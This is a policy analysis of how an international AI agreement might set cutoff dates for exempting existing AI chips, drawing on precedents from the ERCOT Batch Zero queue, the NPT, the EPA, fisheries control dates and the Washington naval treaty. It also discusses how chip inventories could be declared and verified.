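Texas had both a published deadline and a surprise within a few weeks. On 4 March its grid operator, ERCOT, proposed a joint study called Batch Zero to divide 2028–2032 grid capacity among large new users (Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* (2026) describes the draft). To qualify, most developers needed a completed study and a technical model of their project by 10 July. By 24 July most also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).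 That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, a small amount next to the tens of billions it costs to build.

In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told state senators that projects totalling about 205 gigawatts appeared eligible, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand. Another 274 gigawatts had no qualifying study, and 20 gigawatts missed the deadline for the model. These two requirements therefore removed more than half of the requested capacity, but left far more than anyone expects to be built.

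The share of the queue that the deadline created is harder to estimate. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker, shows requests jumping by 172 gigawatts in March, the month of the proposal. But requests had already risen by 270 percent in 2025, according to Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*.

On 3 August, ten days after the deposits were due, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving grid connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. There is no sign of a rush to connect before the pause. Developers had little warning beyond a directive of 10 June, and a half-built data centre cannot be finished in eight weeks.

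The grid pause delayed those who had met the July deadlines, but most kept their places in the queue. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT provisionally kept about 194 gigawatts in Batch Zero in September. It found no public sign by 28 November that the pause had ended.

Developers had reason to complain about the surprise. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that the governor's order listed the information each project must supply but gave no standard for passing. Under draft state rules, a developer who left the queue would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20 percent of the remaining deposit (National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)). Such a rule discourages speculative requests if developers know about it before they file.

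### Secrecy among governments

A city council can surprise developers because a handful of people draft the measure and vote on it the same night. An AI agreement would involve far more people. If each government has a 95 percent chance of keeping a date secret, and leaks are independent, the chance that the date stays secret is 90 percent with two governments, 60 percent with ten and 21 percent with thirty. A company that learned the date could order with confidence while its rivals faced odds of 53 percent. Some governments might tell their own companies the date on purpose.

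Ratification is another obstacle because legislatures debate treaties in public, often for a year or more. Governments could freeze new installations on the day they announce the terms and seek ratification afterwards. The talks themselves could be public. In the earlier timeline, the freeze would move the cutoff from month 18 to month 14. The exempt stock would be 21 percent smaller if it doubles each year and 31 percent smaller if it triples, mainly because four months of ordinary growth would no longer count.

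Governments have applied agreements provisionally before. The United States and seven other countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in January 1948 without waiting for it to enter into force, and the arrangement remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

An executive can also impose a freeze by surprise, as President Richard Nixon did in 1971. He met with a small group of advisers at Camp David for a weekend, and on Sunday evening he announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, effective immediately. Congress had given him the power to do so a year earlier. A president who wanted to stop American companies from installing chips at home would probably need a similar law. Export controls can take effect immediately, but they cover only sales abroad, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel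 mills without authority from Congress. Buyers would learn from the passage of such a law that a freeze was possible, but not when it would start.

Secrecy would be easier if the first signatories were only the United States, China and the few governments that control the factories for chips, memory and lithography machines. If those factories stopped unlicensed deliveries on the first day, other countries could not rush to buy while they decided whether to join. Those countries would have good reason to object, because a handful of richer states would have frozen their chip holdings without consulting them. Including Taiwan would also be a problem, since Beijing does not recognise its government and would resist signing beside it.

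Chip owners would call a secret or same-day cutoff unfair. If chips account for half of the $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI projects for AI capital spending, and delivery takes six months, a same-day cutoff would catch about $250 billion of orders. Governments could reduce the losses by exempting chips in transit, refunding deposits or letting late chips run under monitoring, and they could promise a hearing within 60 days, as Washington state does. But buyers who expected this relief would risk less by ordering early, so a secret date would deter fewer of them from doing so. A freeze that expired without a treaty would also encourage early orders, because companies would expect another freeze and have a few months in which to buy.

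## Retroactive baselines

On the day talks open, negotiators could announce that an AI agreement will exempt only chips installed by the day before. Because the cutoff would already have passed, chips bought after the announcement would not qualify, however quickly they arrived, and companies would have no deadline to beat.

In the earlier example, a chip that cost 83 was worth 97 to a buyer who expected a full exemption, but only 69 to one who expected a shutdown. If the agreement would shut down chips that miss the cutoff, a cutoff in the past would therefore give buyers a reason not to buy instead of a reason to hurry. It would also discourage some ordinary purchases, though a company that expected to earn far more than 83 from the chip would still buy it.

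A retroactive cutoff can prevent a rush only if buyers know the date. In the earlier timeline, talks open in month 6 and governments sign in month 22. If negotiators set the cutoff at month 6 and announce it then, buyers know for the next 16 months that new chips won't qualify. If negotiators reveal it only at signature, buyers have to guess during those months, and some will order chips in the hope of qualifying. Chips installed after month 6 miss the exemption in both cases, but only announcing the date at the start can stop companies from ordering them.

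A fixed past date also keeps the exempt stock from growing if signing is delayed. If the cutoff instead moved back with a six-month delay, ordinary growth would enlarge the exempt stock by 41 to 73 percent.

The drawback is that a retroactive date could exclude most of the existing hardware the exemption is meant to protect. If companies kept buying as usual and the world's stock doubled every year, 60 percent of the chips in place at signature would have arrived in the previous 16 months, too late to qualify. If the stock tripled every year, the share would be 77 percent.

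### Nuclear weapons and 1 January 1967

The best-known retroactive cutoff date in arms control is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX, in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed this definition on 24 August 1967, almost eight months after the cutoff, according to a history by the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (translation provided by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2017). The two powers wanted to prevent a country that built a bomb later from qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, and nobody changed the definition afterwards.

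Five states qualified as nuclear-weapon states, including France and China, which did not join the treaty until the 1990s. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel have all stayed outside the treaty. Under the 1967 rule, they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

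The date has lasted partly because it is hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government that tested a bomb in 1970 could not reasonably hope the others would move the date for it.

The treaty is weaker evidence that a past date prevents a rush, because hardly any country could have tested a bomb at short notice in 1967 or 1968. India was one of the most likely to do so. *NPT@50*, a study of government papers by the Indian think tank IDSA, reports that India had decided to reject the treaty before the final American and Soviet draft appeared in March 1968, partly to keep its nuclear option open. A past date removes the reward for qualifying late, but that does not restrain a state that doesn't want to join.

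The test also settled which states could have nuclear weapons, but it didn't limit how many weapons each could have. The Soviet arsenal grew several times over by the mid-1980s. An AI agreement would have the same gap if it exempted owners who had chips before a certain date, rather than the chips themselves. Newcomers would have no reason to rush, but the established companies could keep buying.

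The other states feared being "Frozen Indefinitely into Second Class Status" and demanded concessions in return. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) links that phrase to the treaty's article on disarmament. These states obtained a promise of negotiations to end the arms race, help with civilian nuclear power and a conference to review the treaty after five years. Timerbaev cites a remark by Glenn Seaborg, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the "ransom" for their consent was getting somewhat out of control. Countries with few AI chips would probably ask for similar concessions, such as guaranteed access to computing power abroad.

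### Power stations and cleared forests

Domestic laws use past dates too. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant must meet the stricter standard for new plants if its construction began after the EPA published the *proposed* standard. The agency proposed new limits for coal-fired power stations on 19 September 1978 and finalized them in June 1979. The limits applied to stations begun after 18 September 1978, so developers could not avoid them by starting construction during the nine months between the proposal and the final rule. Developers who expected the proposal could still avoid the limits by starting before it was published.

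A cutoff set at the date of a proposal lapses if the proposal is withdrawn. In April 2012 the EPA proposed its first carbon limits for new power stations, and in January 2014 it withdrew that proposal and published a different one. A station begun in 2013 would have counted as new under the first proposal but as existing under the second, so a developer who ignored the first date would have avoided the limits for new stations.

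The European Union's deforestation law has kept its cutoff date through long delays. It bars soy, beef, palm oil, cocoa and several other goods from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. The European Commission adopted its draft on 17 November 2021, almost eleven months after the cutoff, according to European Sources Online. Parliament wanted to move the cutoff back to the end of 2019 and the member governments wanted the end of 2021, but the final law kept 2020. It entered into force on 29 June 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*.

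Companies were supposed to comply from December 2024. The Council of the EU (2024) and Parliament postponed that by a year, and a second delay moved it to December 2026 for large companies and June 2027 for small ones, according to HREDD's *European Union*, an online tracker. A guide that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) updated after the second delay still listed the 2020 cutoff, so the delays have not made goods from land cleared after that date eligible. Similarly, an AI agreement with a retroactive cutoff could wait years for ratification without exempting more chips.

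It is unknown whether the date has saved any forest. Companies have not yet had to comply, and a farmer who clears land can sell to buyers outside the EU. Landowners also had a kind of warning, since the Commission's date matched a goal the United Nations set in 2015 to halt deforestation by 2020.

### Control dates in American fisheries

American fisheries managers face almost the same problem that chip negotiators would. When they limit who may fish, they often base the permits or quotas on past catches. People who expect such limits buy boats and start fishing to build a record. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, this speculative entry leads to a rapid and wasteful increase in fishing, often where there is already too much. It also transfers wealth from people who have invested in the fishery to people who have barely begun.

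The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* explains that people often rush into a fishery when managers are drawing up a new plan for it. Managers respond by announcing a control date early in the process. Fishing after that date may not count toward eligibility if they later limit access. For example, the council chose 9 March 2000 for tuna, swordfish and similar species before it had decided whether limits were necessary.

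Officials usually publish the notices soon after the control date. In the western Gulf of Alaska, they published one on 21 March 2013 for a control date of 1 March. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History in the Western Gulf of Alaska* (2013) states that such a short gap would not prompt speculation beforehand or harm people who fished between the two dates. Most of that year's fishing had also finished by 1 March. Massachusetts set a control date of 2 April 1992 by emergency rule to prevent a surge of licence applications.

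However, a control date is only a warning. The Pacific Fishery Management Council may later choose a different date or impose no limit at all, and fishing before the control date doesn't guarantee anyone a place. According to NOAA Fisheries, managers rarely rescind control dates, but they set new ones and sometimes update old ones. Someone who enters late is therefore betting that the managers will drop the plan or move the date. In the Gulf of Alaska, late entrants would have lost little, because the council there shelved its plan in 2016.

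No study seems to have compared entry before and after control dates across many fisheries, so there is no good estimate of how much speculation they prevent. One suggestive case is Alaska's halibut fishery, where managers gave quota only to people who had owned or leased boats that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988–1990. According to Quimbee's *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, a summary of the resulting court case, managers ended the period in 1990 to prevent speculative fishing and investment in boats. About 3,400 boats landed halibut each year from 1992 to 1994, so there was no late surge. But the fishery was already so crowded that managers opened it for only a few days a year, which gave newcomers another reason to stay away.

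Managers have used control dates for decades, which shows that they believe the dates work but doesn't prove that they do. A control date could even encourage some fishing, because people learn from it that limits are likely, and those who expect managers to update the date have reason to start building a catch record at once.

### Will governments keep to the date?

Owners of chips installed after the cutoff would ask governments to move the date, and buyers would foresee this. Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

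Kydland and Prescott give a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if they expected no flood protection. But once the houses exist, building dams is better than letting them flood. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building there would prevent this.

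The same reasoning applies to a late chip. Let z be the chance that governments, having reached an agreement, move the date far enough to exempt it, and suppose that they would otherwise shut it down. If exempt chips earn m times as much as before, the prospect of an agreement still encourages buying when

$$z\,m > 1$$

A buyer would have to put the chance that governments will relent above 50% if m is 2, but only above 25% if m is 4.

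Whether governments would enforce the cutoff also depends on how many companies ignore it. If only a few bought chips after the date, governments could enforce it against them. If most did, governments would have to switch off 60 to 77 percent of the world's AI chips, and they would probably back down. Each company would therefore watch the others, though a very large one might feel safe ignoring the cutoff even if the others complied.

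The US Congress has set a retroactive cutoff before and later dropped it. In 1979 it began considering a bill that would charge employers for leaving pension plans they shared with other companies. To keep employers from leaving during the debate, the bill applied to anyone who left after 27 February 1979. Before passing it in September 1980, Congress moved that date to 29 April 1980. In 1984 it moved the date again, to the day the bill had become law, so employers who had left during the debate owed nothing.

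An AI agreement could make its cutoff date harder to move by requiring every major party to consent to a change, as the NPT did. Rivalry would help, since exempting chips installed after the date would usually favour one side. But if companies in two rival countries had both bought many chips after the date, their governments might easily agree to exempt both sides' chips.

Milder terms for late chips would probably work better than a threat to shut them all down. The threat would be a stronger deterrent if buyers believed it, but they probably wouldn't. Suppose instead that late chips could run under monitoring, for inference only, as under the partial exemption in the earlier example. A buyer would then value a late chip at 82, almost exactly its cost, so companies would have no reason to rush. Governments would have little reason to relent, because nobody would have to switch any chips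 off.

Early buyers face a similar risk. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, a government would do better in the short run by refusing to protect the patent. Similarly, governments that had won chip owners' support by offering an exemption might later want to withdraw the exemption. Any buyer who expected that would pay less for an exempt chip, which would weaken the rush under an ordinary cutoff too.

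### Owners who bought lawfully

A company that bought chips in month 12 would have broken no rule, and it would object if an agreement signed in month 22 treated those chips worse than chips bought in month 5. The strength of its case would depend on whether it had been warned, what the agreement did to the chips and which country's law applied.

American courts give Congress wide latitude to set retroactive dates. In June 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the pension law's date, a month before Congress moved it for the second time. The justices accepted that Congress had a rational reason to choose a past date, which was to prevent employers from leaving during the debate. An AI agreement would be easier to defend if it restricted only the future use of chips, because such a rule doesn't penalise their purchase. Confiscation would be harder to defend, because in 2015 the Court ruled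 that the government owed compensation when it made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop.

The fisheries cases show that judges look at how old the date is. Federal fisheries law requires managers to consider "present participation", and boat owners who had started fishing for halibut after 1990 argued that a 1993 rule issuing quotas had failed to do so. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the Ninth Circuit ruled against them but considered the three-year gap close to the limit of what was reasonable. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1996) then urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined it.

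A longer gap caused more trouble on the Pacific coast, where managers based quotas for whiting, a relative of cod, on catches up to 2003 but did not start the system until 2011. A court ordered the managers to reconsider because they had not properly weighed more recent fishing. They did so and kept the old years. The fishing company Pacific Dawn (2014) appealed, arguing that the managers had rewarded holders of unused permits at the expense of people who were actually fishing. It lost in 2016, after five more years of dispute.

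Foreign investors may have additional rights under investment treaties. After Spain cut the payments it had promised to existing solar and wind plants, investors brought about fifty arbitration claims, and tribunals awarded them well over €1 billion. A chip buyer who had ignored an announced cutoff would have a weaker claim, because no government had promised that the chip would be exempt. Such claims would be stronger if the date were revealed only at signature. Paying everyone in full for 16 months of purchases would cost about $670 billion if companies spend $500 billion a year on chips, as assumed earlier.

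Governments would also have to prove when each chip arrived. That is harder than dating a nuclear test, which the whole world can detect, or checking satellite archives to see whether trees stood on a plot in 2020. The satellite check is possible because sellers must trace their goods to the plot where they were produced, as EUR-Lex's *Fighting deforestation and forest degradation* explains. But a chip in a rack looks the same whether it arrived in month 5 or month 7. If inspectors first counted chips in month 31, as in the earlier timeline, moving the cutoff from month 18 to month 6 would lengthen the period they had to reconstruct from 13 months to 25.

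### Three to one or two to one

The choice of date also determines how much computing power each rival keeps. Suppose party A has 60 chips when the talks open and 120 when they end, while party B grows from 20 to 60.

| Exemption | Party A | Party B | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held when talks opened | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 | 80 |
| Chips held at signature | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 | 180 |
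| Chips held when talks opened, plus 10 for B | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 | 90 |

Under the early date, half of the chips A owns at signature would not be exempt, compared with two thirds of B's, so B will probably resist that date. Under the late date, B's share rises from 25 to 33 percent while the talks continue, which gives B a reason to prolong them. A's preference is less obvious because its lead shrinks as a ratio but grows from 40 chips to 60. The larger absolute lead could matter more if A cares about how many AI systems it can run at once.

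A rough conversion shows how large a lead the ratio might give. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. That advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. If each doubling of the ratio extends the lead by the same amount, that amount is a little over three months. A ratio of 3 to 1 would then give a lead of about five months, and 2 to 1 about three. The two-month difference would last longer under an agreement, since both sides would be advancing more slowly.

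The United States and China are much further apart than A and B, and the gap has not clearly been closing. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies' stock grew 4.8-fold over 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025 alone. If those trends continued, an early baseline date would leave China a larger share than a late one. But Chinese leaders may expect domestic chip production to change this. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that China is adding power capacity much faster than the United States, and that agreeing to a slowdown now would mean accepting a ceiling just as its advantages become clearer.

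Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to pressure China, through what they call "the threat of throttling", to encourage a mutual deal. If they are right about China, a later date would not be enough, because B is in second place at both 2 to 1 and 3 to 1.

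Public statements from China suggest the same. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026) reports that experts quoted by China's state-run Global Times described American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Amodei's September essay gives them some grounds, since it urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). But state media commentary is a poor guide to what Beijing would accept in private.

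Negotiators could set the cutoff date separately from the division of chips. In the last row of the table, the early date still removes the reason to rush, but B is allowed to install ten more chips. B gets the same ratio as under the late date, with half as many exempt chips in the world, and A's ratio is no worse than it would have been at signature. To address Goldstein and Salib's objection, the agreement could also raise B's allowance in steps or let the ratio expire after some years.

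Countries negotiated a version of this bargain at the Washington naval conference. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the great powers stop building battleships immediately and base their future fleets on the ships they already had. His plan classed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, so it would have been scrapped. Japan had put it into service less than three weeks earlier and refused to give it up. In the end Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States finished two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones.

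The resulting treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American total rather than 60. The government accepted the lower figure partly because the other two powers agreed not to build up most of their Pacific bases. The navy still grew more resentful of the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

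## Declared inventories

The Washington Naval Treaty could list battleships by name, since no navy could keep one secret for long. An AI agreement would need to list millions of near-identical chips, many in buildings that outsiders may not enter. Without a declared inventory that others can check, nobody could tell which chips a party had on the cutoff date.

### What goes on the list

The register that Scher and colleagues propose in the MIRI draft would list the locations, quantities, types and serial numbers of chips, and the links between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They wouldn't have to give the owner or the installation date, because the draft treats old and new chips alike. If chips installed by a cutoff date were exempt, the register would have to record installation dates, and owners too if the exemption ended when a chip was sold.

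The installation date is the hardest entry to check. Factory records narrow the range of possible dates, because a chip can't be installed before it is made. If installation takes up to three months, most of the chips with uncertain dates would be those shipped in the last quarter before the cutoff. Chips shipped in that quarter would make up 16 percent of a stock that doubles each year and 24 percent of one that triples. Inspectors would need invoices and power bills mainly for these chips.

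### How inspectors would check it

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Chipmakers | How many chips exist and when they were made | Where they went |
| Sales | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | The first buyers | Later resale |
| Customs | The governments on both sides of a border | Chips entering or leaving a country | Mislabelled goods, moves within a country |
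| Power | Utilities | Whether a site could run what it declares | Idle chips |
| Visits | Inspectors | What is in the racks that day | Earlier dates, sites nobody listed |

Records are more useful when they can be checked against each other. An export, for example, should appear in both countries' customs figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. It describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling.

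Power records provide a similar check on a declared inventory. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total demand at roughly twice that of its chips. A site that declares 20,000 H100s should need about 28 megawatts at full load. If the meter never passes 15 megawatts, many of the chips are idle or missing, while a reading of 40 megawatts means the site has other equipment or more chips than it declared.

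A buyer should also have enough space for the hardware it buys. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. The indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that the Southeast Asian company had no room to store or use so many servers. If that is true, comparing its orders with its floor space would have revealed the mismatch.

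Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that they visit declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If a fraction f of the entries is false, a sample of n entries includes at least one false entry with probability

$$1-(1-f)^{n}$$

If 1 percent of the entries in an inventory are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Cameras and guarded perimeters could then keep chips from leaving between visits. But sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that the owner left off it.

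Chips could eventually report their own positions. A chip would exchange signals with servers at known places, and the delay would set an upper limit on its distance from each server. A reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable state.

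### Reasons to overstate and to understate

An owner's reason to lie depends on what the agreement does with the declared number. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips.

| Rule | Outcome if honest | False declaration | Outcome if undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota equal to declared holdings | May run 100,000 | 125,000 | May run 125,000 |
| Quota one fifth below declared holdings | May run 80,000 | 125,000 | May run 100,000 |
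| Surrender of a fifth of declared chips | Keeps 80,000 | 80,000 | Keeps 84,000, of which 20,000 are hidden |
| Cap of 60,000 | Keeps 60,000 | 60,000 | Keeps 100,000, of which 40,000 are hidden |

Owners gain by overstating their holdings when exemptions or quotas are based on them, and by understating them when holdings are capped or must be surrendered. Both kinds of misreporting have happened. When the European Union started emissions trading in 2005, governments gave out permits based largely on companies' own reports of their past emissions. The first audited emissions, published in spring 2006, were about 4 percent below the number of permits, and the permit price roughly halved within weeks. Some companies had cut their emissions, so inflated reports explain only part of the surplus.

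Understating inventories is more familiar in arms control. In 1990, while NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks and artillery in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty would not count them. The move was lawful, but the Soviet Union also left out equipment it had assigned to coastal and naval units, and other governments held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count it. A cap on the chips within a country's borders would similarly encourage companies to install chips abroad.

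Inspectors can catch owners who overstate their inventories much more easily than owners who hide chips, because they can ask to see declared chips but have to search for hidden ones. An exemption therefore partly offsets the rush it causes by giving owners a reason to declare their chips, whereas a general shutdown would give them a reason to leave them undeclared.

The size of the penalty matters too. If inspectors catch a false entry with probability c, and the lie is worth v per chip, it stops paying when the penalty F satisfies

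$$F > \frac{1-c}{c}\,v$$

If random checks catch half of false entries, the penalty only has to exceed the gain, so losing one real exemption for each invented chip would be about enough. For hidden chips, a rough guide is Epoch AI's central guess that reporters and investigators have detected about a quarter of smuggled computing power. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed three times the chip's value. A large fine might deter a company, but probably not a government that wants a secret reserve.

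An exemption based on installation dates also creates a temptation to declare the right number of chips with the wrong dates. Random visits wouldn't reveal this, since every chip would be in its rack. Factory records would show which chips were made after the cutoff.

### MIRI's first two years

The MIRI draft separates two tasks. Each government has to find the chips in its own territory, and other governments have to confirm that it has not missed or hidden any. Governments would have 120 days to find their chips.

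Appendix D of the same paper sets out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long a cluster at the lower size limit would take to carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold above which training is banned.

| Deadline for monitoring | Clusters, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
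| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the training times, so the smallest clusters in each group would have little chance to finish a banned run before inspectors reached them. The largest clusters still could, since 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the agreement starts.

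On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days, they would check the sales records of chip and server makers, interview people who build and maintain data centres, and inspect places with unusual power use. By day 100, all owners should have reported their covered clusters, and crews would be moving those below 1,000 into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. Governments could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs into a monitored site. They could also pay a reduced price for broken boards, so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere.

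The schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline, since it leaves two years for tracking down the smallest covered clusters. The register on day 120 would be good for large sites but incomplete for small ones. This matters less for MIRI's purposes, because most chips are in large facilities and doing anything forbidden with a small cluster takes a long time. But under an exemption, authorities would have to decide what to do with a cluster of 50 chips that turns up in month 20. Exempting it would leave owners little reason to report on time, while punishing its owner would keep others who had missed the deadline silent. Authorities could instead let latecomers declare without a penalty but deny them the exemption.

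Small facilities are also harder for outsiders to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) in a set of satellite images, but missed all those below. The cooling equipment at a site of that size is conspicuous for such a small building, while a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can have the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten's size estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is, they think even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

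### How many chips anyone can trace today

Nobody has a complete list of AI chips and their owners. Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, attributes 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to named companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of sales up to the end of 2025.

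Epoch AI's figures on who owns the chips don't show where they are. It had identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. The ownership figures follow sales to the first customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. They also treat all Chinese buyers as a single group, which includes every chip Huawei makes, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026).

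The owners could fill many of these gaps themselves. Five companies hold an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power and know where their chips are, so their asset registers would cover most of the stock within days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Many of those are probably in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from court cases and press reports alleging the diversion of nearly 300,000, adjusts for undetected smuggling and false allegations, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales and gives about 700,000.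 The two are not fully independent, because they use some of the same cases and reports.

As a partial check, customs figures released in October 2026 suggest that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The ownership figures put the Chinese share at 5.5 percent without smuggled chips, and adding 660,000 raises it to nearly 9 percent. The two methods cover different periods, so the agreement may be partly luck.

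An inventory check at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, failed to account for about 50,000 Nvidia processors. The company had imported at least 136,000, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, reports that Megaspeed's ownership network may have Chinese ties. It also says its findings almost certainly understate how many chips have been diverted, because it counted only those that the documents explicitly mention.

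### What one percent amounts to

Suppose inspectors find 99 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. They would miss about 202,000, enough for some 12,600 unmonitored clusters of 16, each needing two years to reach the training limit. The same hardware could instead fill two clusters of 100,000, each large enough to train a leading model. If it were all in one place, it could carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about an hour and a half. A 1 percent error could therefore be nearly harmless or very serious, depending on how many of the missed chips were together. Better methods of training across several sites would make scattered chips more dangerous.

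Inspectors could look for a gap of this size by adding up the declarations and comparing them with production. If M is the number of chips made, D the number declared, S the number scrapped with proof and T the number unsold or in transit, the unexplained remainder is

$$U = M - (D + S + T)$$

Epoch AI's estimates of M have twofold ranges, which makes them far too rough for this. The makers' records are much better. But owners have been discarding chips for years without keeping disposal certificates. If 2 percent of the stock had been scrapped unrecorded, the remainder would be 400,000 chips even if everyone were honest. Governments could reduce that problem by asking companies now to keep proof of disposal.

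### First declarations in arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. That October it sent its first inventory to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inventory listed the nuclear material but did not disclose the weapons, which President F.W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced. The figures didn't match at first, so the agency re-examined the plant's waste uranium to narrow the gap. By late 1993 it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It did not reach the broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

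North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples from equipment and waste, and within months laboratories found signs that the country had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The agency demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders have never established exactly how much plutonium it had by then.

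Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries must declare their stocks and factories within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them. Declarations of factories have worked well. Scher and colleagues note that governments have declared 97 and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most. Declarations of stocks have been less reliable. Albania belonged to the treaty from its start in 1997 but declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent only in 2003, after officials came across it in old bunkers. Libya declared its mustard gas in 2004, but in 2011 the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi reported hundreds of shells he had withheld. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013 and then amended its list repeatedly under questioning. Inspectors still had 19 unresolved issues when Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government's cooperation has since led them to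 suspect more than a hundred further sites.

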